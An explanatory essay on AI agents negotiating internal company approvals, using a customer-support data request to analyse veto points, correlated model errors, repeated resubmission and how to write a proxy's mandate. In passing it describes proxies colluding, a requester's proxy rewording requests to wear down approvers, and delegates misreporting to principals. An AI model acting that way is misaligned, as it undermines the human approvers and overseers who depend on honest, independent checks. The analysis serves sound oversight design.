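# What happens to human veto points when AI proxies negotiate internal approvals

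## Approvals, veto points and negotiating proxies

An internal approval is the consent that one part of an organisation must obtain from another before it spends money, uses information or carries out a plan. For example, a hospital department asks finance before it buys a scanner, and a product team asks the privacy office before it launches a feature. People have usually made these requests themselves, by form, email or meeting. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps using tools such as email and databases. They can now write the request, answer questions about it and bargain over its terms. They can also work for the person whose consent the rules require.

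Auditors treat approvals as part of internal control. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, defines internal control in *An Introduction to Internal Control* as the rules, processes and procedures an organisation sets up to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. Becker, an accounting-training firm, lists approvals among the standard control activities, along with reconciliations and the segregation of duties (splitting a task so that nobody can complete it alone). The latest federal rulebook, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), prioritises preventive controls. An approval is preventive when it comes before the money leaves or the data moves, while refusing is still easy.

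Incentives are another reason to have a separate approver. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A separate approver brings knowledge the team lacks and has no launch date to meet. Krieger added that self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. An approval step can therefore record a signature without performing its control function, which is to stop or improve bad requests.

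### The parties to a request

Suppose an analytics team wants 24 months of customer-support records to study why customers leave. Company rules require consent from the support team, which owns the records; a privacy reviewer, who checks any new use of personal data; and a budget owner, who pays for extraction and storage. The analytics team is the requester, the person or team that wants permission, money or information. The other three are approvers, the people or teams whose consent the organisation's rules require. Each approver's decision is a veto point, a step at which one approver's refusal stops the request.

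A principal is the person or team an agent acts for, and a proxy is an AI agent that negotiates for a principal with other people or their agents. Requesters and approvers can both be principals. Software that only summarises the request for the privacy reviewer is not a proxy, because it doesn't negotiate, though its summary may still influence the decision.

The reservation value is the worst set of terms a principal would accept rather than have no agreement. If the analytics team could do useful work with 12 months of records but would drop the project if offered less, its reservation value is 12 months. The mandate is the set of limits within which the proxy may agree, disclose or commit without asking. A careful team might let its proxy settle alone for 18 months or more but require it to ask about anything from 12 months up to 18. That middle range is an ask-first band. The mandate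 can therefore be narrower than what the principal would accept, and often should be, since a team may want to look at a poor deal before taking it.

What happens if an approver refuses is the reversion outcome. Here the analysts would carry on with the monthly complaint totals they already have.

### Where the idea of a veto point comes from

The term "veto point" comes from political science. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, asked why doctors' associations had defeated national health insurance in some European countries and lost in others. The profession's strength does not explain the Swedish case. Swedish doctors were scarcer than French or Swiss doctors, with one for every 1,120 inhabitants in 1959, against one for every 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland, and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association. Yet they lost the most. Sweden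 adopted national health insurance and fee regulation, and in 1969 it put every hospital doctor on a salary and ended their right to practise privately. Swiss politicians faced a less tightly protected profession but had still not managed to enact national health insurance by 1970.

Immergut's explanation is based on the chain of decisions a law must pass through. The Swedish cabinet had a secure majority in parliament, so nobody, including doctors, could overturn its decisions at a later stage. French cabinets of the Fourth Republic lacked stable majorities, which gave power to groups with allies in parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum after both cabinet and parliament had agreed. A group's power to block a law came from having access to a stage where the law could be stopped, not from its membership or money.

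The lesson carries over to companies fairly well. A privacy reviewer can stop the analytics request because a rule routes it to the reviewer. If the company changes the process so that requests below a certain risk score skip the reviewer, the reviewer keeps the same title and expertise but can no longer stop those requests. Immergut also observed that political actors fight to move decisions into whichever arena suits them. Introducing proxies can also move decisions into a different arena, even if no one intends it.

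Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, shifted attention from the place where a veto can occur to the actor who holds it. A veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each collective player is more united internally.

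For negotiating proxies the more useful idea comes from Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*. All the outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo form what the book calls the winset, and the player who makes a "take it or leave it" proposal, the agenda setter, picks from that set the outcome it likes best. The analytics request shows how this works. Write *m* for the number of months released, and suppose that:

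- the analytics team accepts *m* ≥ 12;
- the support team accepts *m* ≤ 18;
- the privacy reviewer accepts *m* ≤ 15, with names and addresses removed;
- the budget owner accepts *m* ≤ 20.

Every approver would accept any figure from 12 to 15 months, provided the names and addresses are removed. If the analytics team writes the proposal and knows these limits, it asks for 15 months. If the support team writes it and prefers to release as little as possible, the figure is 12. Every approver keeps their veto in both cases, yet the result differs by three months depending on who drafts the proposal. Tsebelis points out that the drafter's advantage shrinks with the winset. If the privacy reviewer's ceiling were 12 months, only one deal would be possible and it would hardly matter who proposed it. A proxy that assembles the package for signature has the drafter's advantage.

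The analogy has limits. A chief executive can usually overrule a company's approver, but no one can overrule a parliamentary chamber with a constitutional veto. Approvers also often start without a fixed position and form one by asking questions, so a process that removes the questions may change what they would accept. Whether a veto is good depends on what it blocks, and a privacy reviewer can stop a valuable data request as well as a reckless one. Tsebelis declined to rank political systems by how easily they change policy, because people who dislike the status quo will want quick change and its defenders will not.

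### Three ways to arrange the proxies

The effect on the human approver depends mostly on who signs, and on what happens if the approver does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who negotiates | What a person can still stop | If the approver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requester has a proxy | The requester's proxy and the human approver | Any term, at any point in the talks | The request waits |
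| Both sides have proxies and a person signs | The two proxies | The finished package, before it takes effect | The request waits |
| The approver's proxy signs and a person may override | The two proxies | Whatever the person notices while it is still reversible | The request goes through |

When only the analytics team has a proxy, the privacy reviewer still handles the whole conversation personally, though with a tireless and well-prepared counterpart. The reviewer can ask why the team needs 24 months and refuse if the answer is weak. The main new burden is volume, because when a request takes almost no effort to write, an approver may receive many more of them, each with a polished justification.

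When both sides use proxies and a person signs, the reviewer receives a package of terms: 15 months, names removed, and deletion after a year. The reviewer can still stop it by refusing. But unless the process preserves a record, the reviewer no longer sees how the proxies reached those terms, including the alternatives they dropped and any questions that got evasive replies. The reviewer keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority, effective control over the decision, may have shifted to whoever holds the information.

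With an override, approval becomes the default. The reviewer's proxy consents, the support team's system releases the records, and the reviewer then has to find a reason to step in. That may be tolerable for a budget commitment, because the company can often cancel before it pays. But once records are released, an override can't undo what analysts have already read, and copies may have spread to other systems. A delay between signature and release would restore some control, provided somebody reads the notice during the delay.

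A single request can mix these arrangements. The budget owner might let a proxy sign for small sums while the privacy reviewer signs in person. The reviewer can still stop the whole request by refusing, since the rules require every consent. But this protects the budget poorly, because a privacy reviewer has no particular reason to notice that the storage bill is too high.

### A design with a mediator

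The fullest public description of how such negotiations might run is a 2026 proposal from the research organisation Forethought. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a set of designs for AI tools that help groups reach agreements. One of them, automated negotiation, gives each party an AI delegate, which is a proxy in the sense used here. The delegate reads background documents, asks its principal about points it is unsure of and builds a model of what the principal wants. It then talks to the other delegates through a neutral mediator, a separate AI system run by a trusted third party.

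The mediator may hear private information from each side and must not pass it to the other. It looks for deals that all parties would think well of and proposes them to the delegates. Each delegate returns to its principal with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, explaining why a better deal would be hard to get. The delegate also consults its principal earlier if an issue is important enough and the delegate is not confident it can predict the principal's view.

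In the analytics case, the support team could tell the mediator that it would release 18 months of data, and the analysts could admit that 12 would be enough, without either team learning the other's figure. The people would then judge a concrete offer. The sketch is therefore one of the arrangements in which both sides have proxies and a person signs.

Forethought acknowledges that impossibility theorems imply a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position to the mediator, unless the design gives up many good deals. The realistic aim is therefore to make lying rarely worthwhile or hard to time. Forethought also judges that the security needed for high-stakes use does not yet exist, and that nobody has solved how to align a delegate with its principal's real interests rather than with what pleases the principal in the moment. It suggests starting with small matters inside an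 organisation, such as the office thermostat setting.

An internal approval, unlike a thermostat setting, is meant to protect people who are absent from the negotiation. The mediator's task is to satisfy the parties, and the customers whose complaints fill the support records are not among them. The privacy reviewer is there partly on the customers' behalf. If the reviewer's delegate learns the reviewer's preferences from hurried past decisions, the mediator will find deals that suit a hurried reviewer, and the approval may not protect the customers even if the parties bargain well.

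### What companies let agents do today

Companies have put agents into internal approvals, but in the best-documented cases the agents sort requests against rules and do little or no bargaining. On 22 October 2026 Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, announced agents that handle employees' requests to IT, HR and workplace teams. *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the work includes access approvals and building badges as well as onboarding and laptops. The agent identifies what the employee wants and chooses the next step. A companion product then runs a workflow that an administrator has built from company policy. The administrator exercises judgement once for a whole class of requests, when writing the rule.

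In the product's first five weeks of early access, 300 customers ran 6 million workflow executions. The vendor estimates that it saved 500,000 hours of manual work. If that estimate covers the same runs, each saved an average of five minutes, which suggests routine tasks more than contested approvals. Neither figure measures how many bad requests the workflows stopped.

Meta's reviews of new products are closer to the analytics example. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and integrity assessments. Previously, human assessors had to clear a feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. Human review was no longer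 the default, but remained available for new kinds of risk or when the team requested it. In Immergut's terms, the assessors lost their place in the chain of decisions even though they still had their expertise.

Meta disputed the more pessimistic reading, telling NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including youth risk and AI safety. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, later described AI as assisting experts by identifying legal requirements, prefilling documents and flagging possible problems, and said that it strengthens their decisions. Assistance and automation can coexist, since one system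 can prepare hard cases for experts and clear easy ones by itself. The 90% figure was the upper end of what Meta planned to automate, though, and should not be read as a measured rate.

There is less evidence on the requester's side. In *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an ‘AI Chief of Staff’*, Small (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some Meta employees use an agent called My Claw, which has access to their chat logs and work files. These contain much of the information a requester's proxy would need, and a colleague on the other side of the negotiation might want it too.

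Examples of deployed agents bargaining are easier to find between companies than inside them. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that reach binding deals with suppliers. Much of the experimental evidence, including Project Deal, also comes from markets, where each side is supposed to look after itself and a supplier that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. In an internal approval, by contrast, the support team and the analysts work for the same company, and the approver's job is to protect interests beyond the team's own.

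*Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a Google DeepMind primer for business leaders, gave an example of more open-ended negotiation, in which a firm asks agents to cut the carbon footprint of its raw materials by 25% without raising costs. The agents would have to research suppliers, solicit bids and negotiate contracts, and no agent available in early 2026 could do all of it. Models have improved considerably since. Gonzalez expected that agents would soon pursue such goals for days or weeks before reporting back to a person. By then, the approver would be looking at a finished deal that had already taken a lot of work.

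## Deciding which approvals a proxy may handle

When a proxy takes over an approval, the company's loss depends on the purpose the approval served. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weaker one run unattended on a simple task. A company makes the same kind of choice when it delegates approvals. Evidence that a proxy could judge requests as well as the privacy reviewer would be useful, but the company also needs to know what else the review contributes.

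### What approval steps are for

Approvals serve at least four purposes. They screen out bad requests, settle who bears a cost, pass on information, and separate duties so that nobody approves their own request. A single signature often serves more than one purpose. In the running example, where analysts want 24 months of customer-support records, the privacy reviewer mainly screens the request and the budget owner mainly settles who bears the cost. The support team knows the records best, so the analysts also learn about defects in the data when they seek the team's consent.

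People usually think of approvals as a way to screen requests. A privacy reviewer, for example, asks whether analysts need customers' names and refuses if they can't explain why. A proxy can apply written rules to such requests, probably more consistently than a tired person. But the company loses a separate human judgement on cases the rules don't cover. If the same AI model also serves the other approvers, one approver is also less likely to catch what another missed.

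Screening has some of its effect before anyone files a request. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies oversee digital projects. Dedicated reviewers for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable authority, including vetoes. Some officials described "self-censorship", in which teams reduced a project's scope before involving the reviewers. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, and some of the cuts may have removed useful work. Still, a team that expects an instant answer from a proxy, without losing goodwill, has less reason to trim its request first.

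Deciding who pays is easier to delegate. If the proxies split the extraction bill badly, one team pays too much and another too little, and the finance department can correct the split next quarter. The budget owner does lose track of what the team has promised in total, because each of thirty small agreements can look affordable on its own. Harm to outsiders needs separate treatment, since no transfer between two budgets compensates a customer whose complaint has leaked.

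People exchange information during an approval that is easy to overlook because no form has a field for it. A support manager might mention that the March records are incomplete, or that another team ran the same study last year. A proxy can pass this on only if somebody has written it down or told the proxy. If the proxy handles the whole exchange, the manager may also never hear about the analysts' new study, and so can't warn them when the record format changes. Schmitz and colleagues' interviewees reported more success where steering teams brought oversight experts into project management, which suggests that direct contact has some value of its own. A short notice to both managers would recover part of that value.

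Separation of duties depends on who makes each decision, and a proxy's skill does little to preserve it. When one employee requests a payment and another must approve it, fraud normally takes two people. Suppose that the analytics team needs the support team's consent, and that analytics engineers maintain the proxy that gives it. They could change the proxy's instructions, and the analytics team would in effect be approving its own request. Having different people control the two teams' proxies prevents that, although the proxies might still collude. The company also loses a named person who can explain why they consented, unless it makes someone answerable for what the proxy accepts.

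### What a second and third signature add

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models organisations whose members screen projects and make honest mistakes, sometimes rejecting a good project or accepting a bad one. In the paper's hierarchy, a project reaches the second bureau only if the first accepts it, and goes ahead only if both do. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can take up a project alone, so a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance at the other.

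Let *p* be the probability that one screen passes a given project. If the judgements are independent, a hierarchy passes the project with probability *p*², and a polyarchy passes it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, which is always at least as large. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. If the screens are equally fallible, a hierarchy is better when avoiding bad projects matters more than accepting good ones, as it usually does when a company is deciding whether to release customer records.

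Internal approvals that need every signature work like a hierarchy, even when the approvers have equal rank. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to *n* approvers, who together pass a project with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose that each of the three approvers in the analytics case passes 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones. If they judge independently, all three consent to:

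- 0.9³ = 72.9% of good requests;
- 0.2³ = 0.8% of bad requests.

One approver would let through 20% of bad requests, two would let through 4%, and three would let through 0.8%. But three approvers would also refuse 27.1% of good requests, compared with 19% for two. In a batch of 100 requests, 20 of them bad, adding the third approver would stop about 0.6 more bad requests and 6.5 more good ones. Even ignoring the approver's time, that is worthwhile only if approving a bad request does at least ten times as much harm as approving a good one does good. Reviewing in sequence keeps the added time modest, because later approvers never see what earlier ones refused. A bad request then takes 1.24 reviews on average, compared with three if everyone reviews every request.

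These benefits depend on the approvers judging independently, which Sah and Stiglitz state as an assumption. If all three used the same model with the same instructions to read the same file, they might share one judgement, so that whatever the first passed, the others would pass too. The pass rates would then return to 90% for good requests and 20% for bad ones, and three approvers would screen no better than one. Bad requests would get through 25 times as often as they would with independent approvers.

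Even partial dependence lets many more bad requests through. Suppose the three share one judgement on a fraction *c* of requests and judge independently on the rest. The pass rate for bad requests is then 0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*). If *c* is one quarter, the pass rate is 5.6%, seven times the independent rate.

People don't judge independently either, particularly if they all read the same summary. They may also be less careful because they expect somebody else to check. Sah and Stiglitz showed that when members choose their own thresholds, those in a hierarchy screen less strictly than those in a polyarchy, since each knows that another screen exists. That is reasonable if the other screen is real, but a privacy reviewer who lets a doubtful case through because the support team will look at it too is relying on a check that may no longer exist.

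### How often models share mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two sets of benchmark results, one covering 349 models and the other 71, as well as a résumé task. On the smaller set, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. These pairs are extreme, but the paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which matters more for anyone choosing proxies. A company should not expect newer models' errors to be independent, even though they make fewer of them.

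Adding more models to a panel may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote was wrong on nearly one question in six, whereas 15 independent models that were each right 80% of the time would produce a wrong majority on fewer than one in 200.

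The models' disagreement in the same data was sometimes useful, since at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A veto would let a lone dissenting model stop a request that a majority vote would approve. But if all 15 had to agree, one model's error could also block a good request, and the company would still need someone to work out which model was right.

Using different vendors may reduce the overlap in proxies' errors, but it is hard to predict by how much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 difficult science questions. All four models tested missed six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and Claude shared a wrong answer, both tended to have high confidence in it. The comparison was exploratory, and one test, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. The results are a reason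 to doubt that agreement between two vendors' models proves a request is sound, but they don't show how much protection a second vendor adds.

None of these percentages can be used as *c* in the formula above, because they mostly describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. An approval has only two outcomes, so two approvers who both pass a bad request have made the same error. The useful figure is the share of bad requests passed by the first approver that the second also passes. In the example, 20% would mean that their errors are independent, while a figure close to 100% would mean that the second signature adds almost nothing. A company could roughly estimate this share from old requests that it later regretted granting.

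### What happens when requesters can ask again

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used the same multiplication to explain why programmes that everyone seems to support still fail, in *Implementation* (1973), a book about a federal programme in Oakland, California. Each required clearance multiplies the chance of success by a number below one. A programme that needs 70 clearances, each 99% likely, has only about a 49% chance of getting them all. At 95% each, its chance is below 3%, so by this arithmetic it is surprising that any large programme succeeds.

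Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people who want a programme keep trying after the first refusal. They can ask again, bundle several clearances into one package, build a bandwagon in which early consents make later ones more likely, or settle for a smaller programme. Once the model includes these tactics, success looks much less remarkable.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, credited Bowen with relaxing the independence assumption, but found no empirical basis for the original model's probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The 90% and 20% used here have no empirical basis either. They were invented to show how the parts of an approval process interact, and a real company's rates could be very different.

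Bowen saw persistence as mostly good because it rescued programmes that deserved to succeed, but it also rescues bad requests. Effort used to limit persistence, because asking again took an employee an afternoon and used up some goodwill. A proxy removes most of that burden. Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy permanently discards rejected projects. If requesters can resubmit, each new attempt works like another firm in a polyarchy, giving a bad project another chance to be approved by mistake.

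Suppose that the analysts' proxy sends a bad request to all three approvers 50 times, and that every approver judges each attempt afresh. The chance that at least one attempt wins all three consents is:

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose that a consent stays valid once an approver has given it. The proxy can then work on the three approvers separately. With up to ten tries at each, its chance is:

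[1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰]³ ≈ 71%.

The second approach also takes fewer reviews, about 13 on average compared with about 51 for the first. Keeping old consents helps a persistent proxy much more than a generous limit on full resubmissions does, even though keeping them looks harmless.

| Tries allowed at each approver, with consents kept | Good requests that pass | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 0.8% |
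| 2 | 97.0% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 30.4% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 71.1% |

Most of the good requests that approvers first refuse are approved on the second try. Few good requests remain by the third, and nearly all the requests approved from then on are bad. Given these figures, a company should probably allow one resubmission and make further ones hard to get.

The calculation assumes that an approver judges each attempt independently of the last. But an approver who remembers the earlier refusal will ask what has changed, and will refuse again if nothing has. If every approver did so reliably, bad requests would still pass only 0.8% of the time, however often the proxy asked. An approver's proxy could do this too, if the company gives it the log of past refusals. Each approver's consistency over time helps the company, but bad requests are more likely to pass when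 different approvers judge alike. If three approvers shared a single judgement that varied from one attempt to the next, ten full resubmissions would get a bad request through 89% of the time.

Learning by the requester's proxy breaks the assumption in the other direction. The proxy can use the reason given for a refusal to write the next request, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first. Often the approval is meant to improve requests in this way. If the reviewer objects to customers' names and the analysts remove them, a bad request has become a good one. Schmitz and colleagues' interviewees described such rounds of revision as slow but frequent. Revision becomes a problem when the proxy rewords a request without changing its terms.

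A company can separate these cases by requiring each resubmission to list the terms that have changed. The request should go back to the same approver, together with the earlier refusals. Other approvers' consent to the old version should lapse if a changed term affects them. For example, a support manager who agreed to release 12 months of records should be asked again if the request increases to 18 months.

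### A rule for sorting approvals

Software designers already sort agents' actions in a similar way. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" with three stages. Firm rules first block dangerous actions, other rules then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. One aim is to avoid prompting people so often that they approve by reflex. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

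Internal approvals need purpose as well, because a small and reversible payment may still need a second pair of eyes if its requester controls the proxy that would approve it. A workable order of questions is:

1. Does the company ever grant this kind of request? If not, software can refuse it without any negotiation.
2. Does the step separate duties? If so, any proxy that consents must be under the control of someone other than the requester. Where the company can't arrange that, a person should consent.
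3. Can the company cheaply undo a wrong consent, and is the possible loss small? If both are true, a proxy may consent. It should notify the people concerned if the step also passes on information.
4. In all other cases a person decides. A proxy may still collect facts, return incomplete requests and bargain over terms.

The limit on losses in the third question should apply to the combined losses from related requests. Huang and Zhou point out that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination. An analysts' proxy that may obtain three months of records at a time without a human decision could make eight requests and collect all 24 months.

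For the analytics request, the questions lead to a different answer for each approver.

| Approver | Main purpose of the step | Can the company undo a wrong consent? | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget owner | Settling who pays for extraction and storage | Mostly, if it cancels before the work starts | A proxy, up to a quarterly total |
| Support team | Passing on what it knows about the records | No, once the analysts have read them | The support manager, after the proxies have worked out the details |
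| Privacy reviewer | Screening on behalf of customers | No, once the analysts have read them | The reviewer |

A proxy could handle the privacy step if the request were different. If the analysts wanted to keep an anonymous table of complaint totals for one more month, a mistake would do little harm, and the company could delete the table afterwards. If they asked for customers' card numbers, the proxy could apply a firm rule and refuse before the reviewer spent any time on the request.

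The budget owner's proxy should not run on instructions that the analytics team can edit, even for small sums. If the two human signers, the support manager and the privacy reviewer, both decide from summaries written by the same model, an error in those summaries can mislead them both, so at least one of them should read the original request.

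## Setting a proxy's mandate and testing its faithfulness

In the analytics request, the support manager and the privacy reviewer each sign in person, but their proxies can work out the details first. The support team's proxy then needs instructions on what the team cares about, how much it cares, and when to stop and ask. Poor instructions can be hard to notice afterwards, because the proxy may bring back a package the manager is willing to sign but miss one the manager would have much preferred.

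### Turning preferences into a score

A utility function is a formula that gives every possible agreement a score. The simplest kind scores each issue separately and adds up the results, with larger weights on the issues that matter more. Suppose the support team cares about the number of months it releases, *m*, which could be anything from 12 to 24; whether it removes customers' names first; and the number of weeks it has to deliver, *d*, from 2 to 10. Let *n* be 1 if the team removes the names and 0 if it leaves them in. With weights of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, the score is:

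*U* = 0.48 × (24 − *m*)/12 + 0.36 × *n* + 0.16 × (*d* − 2)/8.

The team's favourite package, 12 months of records without names in ten weeks, scores 1. Its least favourite, 24 months of records with names in two weeks, scores 0. Each month of records removed adds 0.04 to the score and each extra week adds 0.02, so one month of records is worth two weeks of time in the formula.

Few managers could write down such weights from scratch, but most could answer a question about a swap, such as whether they would release one more month in exchange for two more weeks. If they find it hard to decide, the ratio is about right, but if they refuse at once, months should get more weight.

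The support team would accept up to 18 months. Suppose it was assuming records without names, delivered in six weeks. That package scores 0.68, which becomes the team's reservation value. But 20 months delivered in ten weeks also scores 0.68, so the formula would let the proxy accept it. If the manager means 18 months to be the limit no matter how long the team has to deliver, the proxy needs that limit as a separate rule.

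The same problem is clearer with customers' names. A package of 12 months with names, delivered in ten weeks, scores 0.64, and the proxy would refuse it. If the manager had given the removal of names a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.36 and changed nothing else, the team's limit of 18 months without names would score 0.62, and the package with names, still at 0.64, would pass. A small error in guessing the weight would decide whether customers' names leave the team. Weights suit burdens that fall on the team, such as staff time. A condition that protects customers should be a rule that no amount of extra time can offset.

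### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking the principal a question is useful only if the answer could change what the proxy does. Suppose the analysts offer two packages, both without names. Package A is 12 months in four weeks and scores 0.88. Package B is 15 months in eight weeks and scores 0.84, so the proxy would choose A.

However, the value of 0.02 per week is an average of two situations that the proxy cannot tell apart. It estimates a 75% chance that the support staff have time to spare, which would make each extra week worth only 0.01, and a 25% chance that they are preparing for a product launch, which would make it worth 0.05.

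| Package B compared with A | Staff have time (75%) | Product launch (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more months to release | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Four more weeks to deliver | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Total | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.04 |

If the proxy asks and learns of a launch, it switches to B and gains 0.08. Otherwise it stays with A and gains nothing. The question is worth 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, the same as half a month of records. In general, the value of a question is the average score of the best choice after the answer, minus the score of the best choice without it. The proxy should ask if that value outweighs the burden of the interruption. If B allowed only two more weeks than A, B would be worse in both situations and the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the proxy was.

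An answer can also apply to several requests. The launch date affects every request that month, so a question worth 0.02 for one request might be worth 0.2 over ten similar ones, with only one interruption. That is a good reason to ask about workload during the first briefing.

The burden of interruptions is likely to influence how people use proxies. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh better decisions against less effort. Attention is already scarce at the AI developer Anthropic, whose staff use agents heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of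 delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude models come from agents waiting for a person. A delay isn't always a problem, though. An approval with no deadline can wait until the afternoon, when the manager can answer several questions together.

The calculation also depends on the proxy's estimate of what it doesn't know. If the proxy put the chance of a launch at 5% instead of 25%, the question would seem worth only 0.004, and the proxy would probably not ask it. So for the decisions that matter most, a company should write down when the proxy must ask.

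### Writing the mandate

AI developers are working on the same problem. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic was weighing how often a negotiating agent should consult its user. One person close to the company said that it had also explored having users supply a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. For the support team, such a document might set these limits:

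| Term | Accept without asking | Ask first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of records | Up to 15 | 16 to 18 | More than 18 |
| Customers' names | Removed, along with account numbers | Removed, but account numbers kept | Kept |
| Time to deliver | Four weeks or more | Two or three weeks | Less than two weeks |

When the terms of a package fall in different columns, the strictest column applies to the whole package. A request for 14 months in three weeks goes to the manager because of the date, even though the proxy could accept 14 months alone. Account numbers are in the middle column because the utility function has no score for them, and the proxy should not invent one.

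The mandate needs a limit on the package's total score as well as limits on separate terms. The worst package that the proxy could accept without approval, 15 months in four weeks, scores 0.76, above the team's reservation value of 0.68. But 18 months in two weeks scores only 0.60, although the manager might approve each term on its own. The mandate should require the proxy to refuse packages below 0.68, or at least to show the manager the score when it asks for approval.

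Because the support manager signs the final package, "accept" means that the proxy may put the terms into the package without asking the manager first. The ask-first band still matters because refusing one term during the talks is much easier than rejecting a finished package that three other people have already accepted. The budget owner's proxy signs for small sums itself, so its acceptance would commit the money.

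A mandate also has to cover what happens over time. If the manager does not answer, the request should wait. An approval should cover only the terms the manager saw, and the limit on months should count earlier releases to the same team. The mandate should name the person who can change it and the date it lapses.

### The duties behind the mandate

Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents have long worked under limits like these. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test of AI negotiators based on five duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of the law on people who act for others. The test uses the log of a negotiation to check whether the AI met each duty.

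| Duty | What it requires of the support team's proxy | How Liu checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never agree to terms worse than the team's limit | Compare each agreement with the limit in force |
| Obedience | Ask before agreeing inside the ask-first band | Look for an earlier approval that covers the terms |
| Confidentiality | Keep the limit and sensitive facts from the analysts | Search everything the agent sent to the other side |
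| Candour | Report the analysts' offers accurately to the manager | Compare the amounts put up for approval with actual offers |
| Diligence | Pursue other remedies if talks stall | See whether the agent escalates when an institution stonewalls |

An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. When no acceptable deal exists, the right outcome is no agreement. Liu reports candour and diligence separately.

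A proxy owes all five duties to its principal, so none of them protects the customers for whom the privacy reviewer partly acts. A faithful proxy for the analysts will also argue well for a weak request. The veto can reflect the approver's decision only if the proxy is faithful, but faithfulness doesn't ensure that the decision is a good one.

### What a short briefing conveys

A principal is more likely to instruct a proxy through a short conversation than with a utility function. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this approach with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell or buy, at what price and in what negotiating style. Their answers became their agents' instructions, and each person had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in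 the company's chat system without human sign-off, though Anthropic said it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste correctly but could not ask whether he needed a second snowboard, which would have settled the matter before any money was spent.

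In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood their tastes. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. An approver might be less satisfied with a proxy that gets about four in ten comparisons wrong, though a limit in months, for example, is easier to state than a taste in novels.

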